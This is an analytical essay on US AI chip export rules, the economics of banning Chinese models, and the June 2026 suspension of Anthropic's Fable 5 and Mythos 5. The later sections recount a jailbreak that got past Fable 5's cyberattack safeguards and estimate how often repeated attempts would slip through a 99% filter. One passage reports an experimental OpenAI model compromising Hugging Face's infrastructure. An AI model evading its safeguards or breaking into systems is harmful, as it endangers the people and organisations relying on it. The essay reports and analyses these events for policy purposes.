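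Suppliers do much of the compliance work. They must find out whether a foreign data center's customers belong to restricted companies and keep records of the center's own checks. If the center can't or won't answer, that is a warning sign, and unless the supplier resolves it, the government will presume the supplier knew of a violation. Even when a sale needs no license, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change of customers could require one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises owners and lenders in allied countries to review their customers too.

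Data centers that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to obtain licenses. According to National Law Review, BIS considers much of this renting to have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies doing it. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority over all such renting, because the agency had backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access and Congress never passed it. A data center may therefore pay lawyers to defend old contracts under a rule that a court could later narrow.

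Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license as well, unless the recipient's ultimate parent is American and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has its own license requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies, and that Israeli chip designers can't qualify for one of the rule's two trusted categories. Israel and the Emirates had signed the San Francisco Declaration days earlier.

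The best-known estimate of the rule's effect concerns Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad. It has released major models every six months, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects that interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all overseas computing, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. It has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

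This forecast comes from an anonymous source and describes a complete cutoff. Licenses could reduce the effect, and Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, although the rule applies there too. American developers have also become better at stopping Chinese firms from training on their models' answers, which has separately slowed Moonshot. In VOA's December report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects those defenses to delay intermediate releases and the loss of computing power to delay flagship models. If Kimi K4 is late, both could be responsible. The effect will also vary among companies, since Zhipu and DeepSeek have already been working with Huawei.

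### Who paid when the rents moved

Before the rule, the option of renting chips abroad seems to have kept Chinese rents down. In April 2026 The Standard reported rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. If that was for an eight-chip B300 server, it comes to a little under $5 per chip per hour. The American index stood at $4.55 in late 2025 and $7.72 in October 2026, so Chinese rents in April were probably close to American ones, even though a server cost almost twice as much to buy in China. The most likely reason is that a Chinese firm facing a high rent at home could use a data center in Malaysia instead. The comparison is rough because long contracts are usually cheaper than short ones.

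B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% after mid-November, one reseller told the South China Morning Post. The American index of B300 rents fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19, as Asian data centers that had lost Chinese customers offered their capacity to American ones. American rents had already been falling during October, so the rule probably caused only part of the drop.

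Cheaper rents for American customers are largely a transfer from data center owners in Southeast Asia. The investment bank Natixis estimates that Chinese firms own or rent 32%, and possibly as much as 63%, of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026). Natixis also cites a model in which a cluster of Nvidia chips bought mostly with debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. If a fully rented cluster lost customers who used 32% of it, its use would drop to 68% and it would lose money until the owner found others.

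The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'* reports that data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often with customer contracts as security. Several bankers have now put deals with Chinese customers on hold. One lender is seeking legal advice about a $255 million loan for chips in Japan, a close ally that isn't on the list of five countries.

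### Local storage and foreign control

European governments also worry about control over cloud services, but as customers of American companies. A European buyer can ask that its data stay in Europe, which an American company can provide from a data center in Frankfurt. It can also ask that no foreign government be able to reach the data or stop the service. Local storage can't guarantee that, because American law can require an American company to hand over data it controls abroad.

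Suppose an American provider charges $100 for a service run from Virginia and $108 for the same service run from Frankfurt, while a European-owned provider charges $130. Local storage adds $8, and excluding the American supplier adds another $22. Treating the full $30 difference as the price of "sovereignty" overstates the cost of the origin rule by more than a third. If the European-owned provider's service lacks features the buyer needs, the true premium is higher than $22.

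A cost estimate for the EU's technology sovereignty proposals of June 2026 should use as its baseline what buyers would pay for European hosting even without the proposals. It should count the one-time expense of switching providers separately from the higher yearly bill. It should also separate subsidies for new European data centers from limits on who may bid, since a government can subsidize data centers without restricting bidders.

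For AI work the percentage premium may be smaller, because a European provider will usually buy the same Nvidia chips as its American rivals. If chips make up 60% of the cost and everything else costs 30% more, the total rises by only 12%. But the buyer then gets less independence than the label suggests. The November rule applies to American-controlled chips in any data center, whoever owns it, and Natixis thinks it may cover ByteDance's data centers in Finland.

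### When a partner state pays a premium

A Japanese or Australian company that would have chosen Nvidia anyway loses nothing when its government excludes Huawei. In *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, written in early 2025, Hmaidi and Chang judged that the AI Diffusion Framework's national caps would make little difference in the short run. They also thought countries would have to accept American rules until someone else could supply high-end chips.

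That point may be close for some work. At American electricity prices, two Huawei 950DTs would cost a partner's data center about $91,000 over four years, against $123,500 for the B300 they could replace when memory limits speed. Barring them would raise the buyer's cost by about $32,000, or 36%. But at the B300's April price of about $69,000, Nvidia's chip would be much cheaper than the two 950DTs. The two options would cost the same at a B300 price of about $87,000. The premium may therefore depend as much on the shortage of Nvidia chips as on Huawei's engineering.

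Few buyers in partner states face this choice yet. Huawei can't fill its Chinese orders, and a small buyer would have to pay for software conversion. Buyers would also face legal risk, because the American warning of May 2025 about Huawei's chips applies to companies abroad too. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025) explains that the warning treats the chips as probably made with American technology without the required license, so buying or using them could itself be a violation.

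Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that buyers outside China will become interested in Huawei's chips once America's best are only slightly better, because Huawei already supplies so many phones and other devices in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Huawei would first need spare production, since Chinese demand absorbs what it makes for now.

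Licensing delays can already cause losses in partner states on the American license list. The Business Times' *'Chilling effect'* quotes a lawyer at White & Case who expects some projects to wait for licenses and others never to get them. If an Indonesian company has paid for a B300 server and waits three months for permission to receive it, it loses about $126,000 in rental income at the late November rate, or 13% of a $960,000 purchase price. An American-owned data center nearby is exempt from the license requirement and can start work.

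Once Huawei has spare chips to export, partner states that exclude it may also miss the discounts Nvidia offers where the two companies compete, even if their buyers never wanted Chinese chips.

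## What model prices show

Huawei has few chips to spare for buyers in partner states, but Chinese AI models are plentiful and include many of the strongest open-weight models. According to Rhodium Group, China is short of computing power, largely because of US export controls, so its strategy is to concentrate on spreading cheap models that come close to the best. Excluding a country is therefore more likely to cost buyers money in models than in other parts of the AI trade.

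Buyers can also switch quickly. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman says people had to be on Facebook because their friends were, but a ChatGPT user loses nothing when a colleague prefers Claude. *The Undercut* reports that the automation company Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expects to save millions of dollars. A ban on DeepSeek would force Lindy to move again and give up those savings.

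### What open models could have saved in 2025

The most detailed study of these prices, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), covers open models regardless of country. It uses OpenRouter's daily records from May to September 2025, which give each model's price and the number of tokens it processed. A token is a word or part of a word, and developers usually charge per million tokens.

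Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and about 96% of spending, so their usage-weighted price per token was roughly six times that of open models. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio closer to eight. Yet open models scored on average 89.6% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

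Competition explains much of the price gap. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5, while 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3, and any of them could undercut the others. The price of an open model therefore tends toward the cost of the computing power needed to run it.

To estimate what users could have saved, Nagle and Yue matched open models to closed ones. They took test scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own benchmarks, and from LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The two sites name models slightly differently, so Nagle and Yue linked the names using software and manual review. They then looked for closed models that cost more than an available open model and did worse on the benchmarks. They assumed that everyone using such a closed model would switch to the better open one.

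This would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter alone in 2025, or 57% to 80% of all spending there, depending on how they matched the models. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, so they scaled the result up using three estimates of the whole market's size, from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion, which gives savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Their preferred figure, $24.8 billion, combines the smallest market estimate with a savings rate of about 70%.

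The scaling assumes that the other 99% of the market resembles OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue think this makes their estimate conservative, because people who choose a service built for comparing models are probably more willing than most to try cheap ones. That may be right about how often buyers overlook open models, but it is less convincing about how much a bank would save by switching to one, since the bank may be paying for support, legal guarantees and reliability that benchmarks don't measure.

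The $24.8 billion is what users of closed models could have saved by switching to open ones. It doesn't measure the cost of banning Chinese models, because a ban takes savings away from people who have already switched. Some of the open models came from Meta, OpenAI or the French company Mistral and would remain available under such a ban. The calculation leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle told Eastwood that companies build a whole ecosystem around a model, so moving may be cheaper in the long run but costly at first.

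Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse, moving everyone who used an open model to a closed one, and estimated the loss at only $350 million to $1.23 billion. This is much closer to what a ban would have cost in 2025, though it covers the whole world and every open model, Chinese or not. The two results differ so much because few people were using open models at the time.

### Prices and use in 2026

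In the first half of 2025, Chinese models handled 4.5% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter. From February 2026 their share was above 30% every week and at one point reached 46%, according to Straight Arrow News' *China weighs pulling AI models as US reliance comes into focus*. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* puts the share at 60% after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. In the 30 days to November 18, the four most used models on the platform were all Chinese, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI*. This growth suggests that Nagle and Yue were at least partly right that buyers were slow to notice cheap alternatives, although the alternatives also improved.

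Published comparisons of Chinese and American prices vary enormously:

| Chinese model | American model | American price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, $0.28 per million output tokens | Claude Opus 4.8, $25 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, $0.14 per million input tokens | GPT-5.5, $5 | 36 |
| Average, $0.18 per million tokens | Average of comparable models, $4 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 12 |
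| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 5 |

The first row comes from Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*, the third from a note by the bank Citi that Straight Arrow News cites, and the last from *The Undercut*. The other two are from Fortune (2026).

The last two rows are the most useful for estimating a price premium, because they compare models with similar benchmark scores. GLM-5.2 came within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 on tests of multi-step tasks. V4 Flash is a small, fast model, and a company that needs Opus 4.8 for difficult legal work can't use V4 Flash instead, however cheap it is. OpenRouter's staff say that Chinese open models typically cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones, which makes the American models 2.5 to 10 times as expensive. These are prices per token, so if the cheaper model needs twice as many tokens to finish a job, a fivefold difference in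 price becomes a 2.5-fold difference in the cost of the job.

Models' share of tokens can be much larger than their share of spending. If Chinese models handle 60% of tokens at a fifth of the price of other models, they receive 23% of the spending.

OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Its users tend to be cost-conscious independent developers and startups, according to Sinolytics, and other sources give a more modest picture. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp. Among Ramp's customers that paid for AI in July, 6.1% paid a platform that serves open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. By comparison, 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Ramp's figure would not count companies that run a downloaded model on their own servers or buy a product with a Chinese model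 inside it.

A survey by the research firm IDC seems to contradict this. *The trade down* reports that 47% of decision-makers at American firms with more than a thousand staff have used a Chinese model for at least one purpose, and one in five say they use one heavily. Both could be true if many large firms use Chinese models for some routine work but spend most of their budget on American ones. Airbnb, for instance, runs customer service on Alibaba's Qwen but says its AI activity overwhelmingly uses American models.

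### What buyers would use instead

The cost of a ban depends on what buyers would use instead, which for many would be an American open-weight model. If that model does the same job, they would pay only the difference in running costs, rather than the fivefold or tenfold price gap with a closed flagship model.

Nagle and Yue found that the average time open models took to match the best closed model on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind them, and so about three months behind Kimi.

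The gap can be larger for particular skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best American ones on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But general benchmarks can miss a weakness in one field, and in October the research group Epoch AI still estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

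A three-month lag may not cost much. Furman compares the best models to ever-faster cars, where a few drivers need 500 miles an hour and everyone else is fine at 100. On this view, a company that sorts customer emails with Kimi could use a slightly older American model and hardly notice. Nolan's figures offer some support. Anthropic's Fable 5, which many people considered the most advanced model on the market, accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic.

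The comparison with cars makes the American substitutes look better than they are, though. The email company cares about how little it can pay for a model that is good enough, and a model with a high benchmark score can still be expensive to run. A November report by two House committee chairmen concluded that the United States lacks open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on both price and performance, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. New American releases from Thinking Machines and Meta have narrowed the gap less than their developers hoped, since they generally have not matched Kimi K3's scale or its appeal to programmers.

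### Is $12 billion a year plausible?

In August 2026 a figure circulated for what a US ban on Chinese models would cost American businesses: up to $12 billion a year. A total like that means little without its author and its inputs. It can still be tested, because any such estimate depends on how much businesses spend on Chinese models and how much more they would pay for a replacement:

extra cost = current spending × (replacement price ÷ Chinese price − 1)

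| What replaces the Chinese model | Price multiple | Extra cost per $1 billion spent now | Current spending needed to reach $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly more expensive open-weight model | 1.5 | $0.5 billion | $24 billion |
| An American model at the low end of the price gap | 2.5 | $1.5 billion | $8 billion |
| An American model of similar quality | 5 | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| An American model at the high end of the price gap | 10 | $9 billion | $1.3 billion |

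The multiple of 1.5 is an assumption. The others follow from the prices above.

OpenRouter's revenue gives a rough idea of how much its users spend on Chinese models. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* estimates that OpenRouter earns $140 million a year and keeps roughly 5% of what its users spend, so they spend about $2.8 billion. If Chinese models handle 55% of the tokens at a fifth of the price of other models, they account for about a fifth of that spending, or $550 million. Replacing them all with models at five times the price would cost an extra $2.2 billion a year, while replacing them with open-weight models at 1.5 times the price would cost an extra $275 million. Some of these users aren't American, so Americans would pay only part of either amount.

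At five times the price, the added cost would reach $12 billion only if American businesses were spending $3 billion a year on Chinese models. That is more than five times the estimate for OpenRouter's users worldwide. It is possible, because many companies rent Chinese models from other providers or run them on their own machines. But those are often larger firms, which, judging by the Ramp data, still spend most of their model budgets on American models.

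Under a ban, only some of the work now done with Chinese models would move to expensive replacements. Suppose 70% moves to open-weight models at 1.5 times the price and 30% to closed models at five times the price. Replacing each $1 billion of current spending would then cost an extra $1.55 billion. If American businesses spend between $1 billion and $3 billion a year on Chinese models, a ban would cost them between $1.6 billion and $4.7 billion a year. The cost would reach $12 billion only if they currently spend $7.7 billion a year.

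Businesses would stop doing some of the work. A company may pay $10,000 a year to have AI summarize every customer call, but not $50,000. If the price rises to $50,000, the company loses whatever the summaries were worth beyond $10,000, which must be less than $40,000. If businesses drop half the work, and the loss on that half averages half the price difference, the total cost is a quarter lower than if they had kept all of it, so an estimate of $12 billion becomes $9 billion.

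However, the formula leaves out two things that would raise its estimate. It doesn't include the cost of rewriting software and testing the replacement, which would fall mostly in the first year. It also assumes that American developers don't raise their prices once their cheapest competitors are gone. If prices rose 10% across the $35.1 billion market that Nagle and Yue assumed for 2025, buyers, including many who had never used a Chinese model, would pay $3.5 billion more. Most of that would be a transfer to the developers, not a net loss to the country.

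A total of $12 billion is a conceivable upper bound if spending outside OpenRouter is large and most of the work has to move to the flagship models, but it looks too high as a central estimate. The quality of American open-weight models matters more than any other input. If the work can move to models priced at 1.5 times those they replace, rather than 5 times, the added cost falls by seven-eighths.

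### Banning a service or banning a file

A ban on Chinese services would stop companies from sending prompts to DeepSeek's own servers, but not from running DeepSeek's weights on machines in the United States.

Such a ban would be fairly cheap, because other companies offer the same open-weight models. If a Chinese host charges $1.00 per million tokens and an American host charges $1.20 for the same model, the premium is 20%. In return, the customer's data no longer passes to a Chinese company, and that company can't change the model without warning or switch it off. Airbnb says it already uses only open Chinese models that approved American providers run.

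Banning the weights as well would address the risks that remain when the model runs at home, such as hidden flaws or weak safeguards, which safety tests of Kimi K3 have tried to measure. But buyers would also have to replace the model itself, so this kind of ban accounts for nearly all of the costs calculated above.

A ban on China's open models would be much harder to enforce, since no one can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Slashdot quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks procurement bans are possible but a complete ban on these models ultimately isn't. Although criminals would keep their copies, even a weakly enforced ban would have a cost, because large American companies with auditors and lawyers would obey it and pay the premium.

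It is also hard to decide which models count as Chinese. Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its programming tool Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi. The legal technology firm Harvey built a model on Kimi K3 and reports that it beats both Kimi K3 and leading American systems on complex legal tasks. Thomson Reuters built its document-review model, Thomson-1, on Snowdon, a system it had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes the difficulty of saying where the foreign model ends and a domestic one begins. A strict rule would make Harvey discard its own work along with Moonshot's, but if the rule were lenient, anyone could avoid it by making a few changes to a Chinese model.

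### The dispute of summer 2026

The argument in Washington over these options intensified after the release of Kimi K3. According to OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign models it found to be stealing American intellectual property, and compared using them to using counterfeit goods. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a slower approach in which officials would use procurement rules, threats of Entity List restrictions and public pressure to get companies to give up Chinese models voluntarily.

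Startups objected first, in a July 22 letter signed by the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. The letter called denying them Chinese open-weight models a "tax on intelligence" that their foreign competitors wouldn't have to pay. It cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, but the survey covered open-weight models in general, so it doesn't show how many founders depended on Chinese ones. The signatories also warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). It is hard to believe that a ban would kill a company whose AI bill is a small share of its costs, but more plausible for one that resells AI at a thin margin.

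Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and others published their own letter in favor of keeping access to downloadable models. They argued that open models strengthen competition and may improve safety. Several of them have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Nolan reports that Microsoft was in early talks with Moonshot about sharing revenue from hosting Kimi K3. Even so, the price difference between GPT-5's two providers and DeepSeek-V3's sixteen supports their argument about competition.

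Anthropic didn't sign. On July 27 Amodei said the company opposed a blanket ban and preferred targeted controls based on a model's capability and risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Taken literally, those controls would also cover American open-weight models with the same capabilities, so they aren't an origin rule. Their cost would depend on where the government set the threshold. If only the few most capable models exceeded it, the company sorting emails could keep its cheap model.

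Senator Tom Cotton wants to start with government purchases. In a letter released by his office, he notes that the Pentagon already bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek. He proposes extending such prohibitions to more Chinese models, banning contractors across the government from using them, and helping to build an open AI industry in the United States. He argues that the ban would also signal demand for American alternatives.

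The cost to a federal contractor of a ban on Chinese models depends on whether the ban covers only its government work or everything it does. Suppose a software company has a $1 million federal contract and spends $400,000 a year on Chinese models, of which $20,000 is for the contract. If replacements cost five times as much, a ban limited to the contract adds $80,000 a year to its costs. A ban covering the whole company adds $1.6 million, more than the contract is worth, so the company would do better to give up the contract. The House report in November called for a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The part on contract work sounds closer to the narrower ban.

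Opponents of a categorical ban have arguments beyond price. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that the law should punish harmful conduct regardless of the technology used. Its example is Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many open models. After an experimental OpenAI model compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, hosted models refused to help with the forensic analysis, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems. The company needed a model that no provider could restrict, and an American open-weight model might have worked as well if a good enough one had been available. Brookings adds that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

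By November the administration was considering a milder measure. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. Companies could still use the cheap models under such a rule, so they would pay more for an alternative only if they feared for their reputation. The rule would be a poor way to reduce risk if it treated a Chinese service and a locally run copy alike, because companies would have less reason to choose the local copy, which is safer.

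American buyers may lose some of these savings even without a ban. Chinese officials and companies have discussed keeping China's most advanced models, including open ones, from foreigners, according to Straight Arrow News. Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ* reports that the American rule on remote access could also delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, into 2027. Companies could keep running models they have already downloaded but would wait longer for better ones, so American businesses that use Chinese models would bear part of the cost of restricting China's computing power.

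## The withdrawal of two American models in June 2026

In June 2026, the United States cut off foreign buyers, including those in allied countries, from two American models. The argument over Chinese models intensified a month later.

Anthropic released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for finding flaws before attackers do. Institutions in about 15 countries had received access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

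Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. By about 10 p.m. the company had disabled both for everyone, though its older models kept working.

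On June 26 a second letter exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. It had been on the market for less than four days before going offline for more than 18 days.

### How a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

Legally, Americans in the United States could have kept using both models. Export law treats anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, and the letter also covered sending the models to any other country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An Indian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle would therefore have needed a license,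 and an American visiting Paris apparently would have needed one too. A provider can't use the location of internet connections to determine which users need a license.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A model's developer usually knows a customer's email address and payment details, but may know nothing about the people using an app the customer built on the model. The order took effect at once and carried criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic could have been prosecuted for letting in one foreigner, whereas it would lose only some revenue by shutting out an American.

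Given more time, a company could check passports, but building a system to do so pays off only if the restriction lasts long enough. Suppose a blocked model would earn $5 million a day from eligible Americans, and a screening system costs $100 million and takes two weeks to build. The company would break even on day 34 of the restriction. If half of that revenue would have moved to the company's older models anyway, it would break even on day 54. Anthropic did not know how long the order would last, and the order ended before either date.

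The June 26 letter granted access by organization instead of by individual. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), it restored access for more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. A provider can quickly check a list of about a hundred known customers. But because the "trusted partners" were American institutions, the French government could not use Mythos 5, even though a French citizen working for a listed company could.

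The shutdown is an imperfect measure of the cost of sorting users, because officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether and may have expected the license requirement to have the same effect. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. The order locked out a smaller share, since some foreign-born staff are citizens or permanent residents.

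### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence services but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials gave their reasons elsewhere. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem, and that the agency believed users could strip away Fable 5's guardrails. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to fix or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

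Anthropic's side describes the same day differently. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, and wouldn't say what the threat was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could do the same things. In the company's later tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable 5, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which no American order could withdraw. If Anthropic is right, foreign attackers could still get almost everything this jailbreak would have given them from other models.

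The government could accept all of that and still worry. Researchers had needed only days to get past the safeguards on a model whose full abilities Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, and the next jailbreak might have released more of those abilities. Anthropic answers that it had expected narrow jailbreaks and had set its filters to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole range of harmful abilities.

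Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA argues that if intelligence agencies had evidence of the danger, the government should have released some of it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for such assessments. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Even strong safeguards may be inadequate, but CAISI's reported assessment makes it harder to tell what standard Fable 5 had failed. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order.

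The legal basis is disputed too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual support for the worry about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for a license requirement covering every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

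### What the government obtained

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to the summary of Lutnick's final letter in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

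| What Anthropic did or promised | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Block the reported jailbreak | Anyone who has the prompts, by trying them again |
| Let the government test major new models and their safeguards before release | The agencies doing the testing |
| Report serious jailbreaks and misuse promptly | Nobody completely, since outsiders can't see what goes unreported |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | The government, though Anthropic named no amounts |
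| Work toward a shared industry standard | Everyone can see whether a standard appears, but the promise has no deadline |

An allied government could test only the filter for itself, and the filter deals with one technique. Even with a 99% block rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors accounts for misuse.

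The filter flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Fable 5 passes these to the weaker Opus 4.8. American and foreign customers therefore both got back a slightly less useful product than they had lost.

The United States did not guarantee access in return. In the final letter, it reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to the Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. An ally could lose the models again over a dispute it has no part in.

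### What customers did

Companies that route requests to many models recorded some of the effects. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in its four days of use, Fable 5 reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's service fell from 65% in May to 61% in June. It returned to 65.1% in July, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. The June figure was about the same as April's, so the dip may be ordinary variation.

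On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) concludes that Anthropic lost this share mainly to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai (Zhipu) released just after the shutdown. The paper reports that GLM's share rose from zero to 6.7%, but its daily figures for an older GLM model imply that the share started between 1% and 2%.

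Other developers' shares suggest an explanation other than the American order, despite the timing. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that the order didn't touch, lost 4.3 percentage points over the same period, more than Anthropic's 3.1, and DeepSeek lost 2.4. A cheap and capable new model would have taken customers from everyone even without the order. The choice of starting week also makes Anthropic's loss look larger, because excitement over Fable 5 had raised its share that week. Compared with the week before the release, Anthropic had lost only 1.5 points.

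A rough calculation suggests that the direct loss of revenue was modest. A month after its launch, Fable 5 made up 11% of spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp data cited by the investor Tunguz. If its share would have been the same during the outage, Anthropic lost at most about 7% of a month's revenue from the customers in that data. Opus 4.8 costs half as much per output token, so if all Fable 5 users switched to it and used it as heavily, the loss was closer to 3.5%. These estimates exclude the cost of the new safeguards and any lasting loss of customers' trust in the company's supply.

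Investors reacted more strongly. Zhipu's shares rose 32.8% on June 15, the first trading day after the shutdown, according to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026). But Zhipu was launching GLM-5.2 at the same time, and The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026) notes that JPMorgan and Bank of America had just raised their bets on the company, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the shutdown.

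The only evidence of harm to users is anecdotal. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, but he did not estimate the cost. The NSA also lost access to Mythos, which it had been using, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Most Fable 5 users had had little time to build anything on it, and they could still use Opus 4.8. The same order a year later, or one covering all of Anthropic's models, could have been far more expensive.

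### Reliability among allies

Allied governments had no special standing. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. The EU had to negotiate with the White House instead of Anthropic. The article lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among those cut off, though it also reports that the agency was still negotiating for access days earlier.

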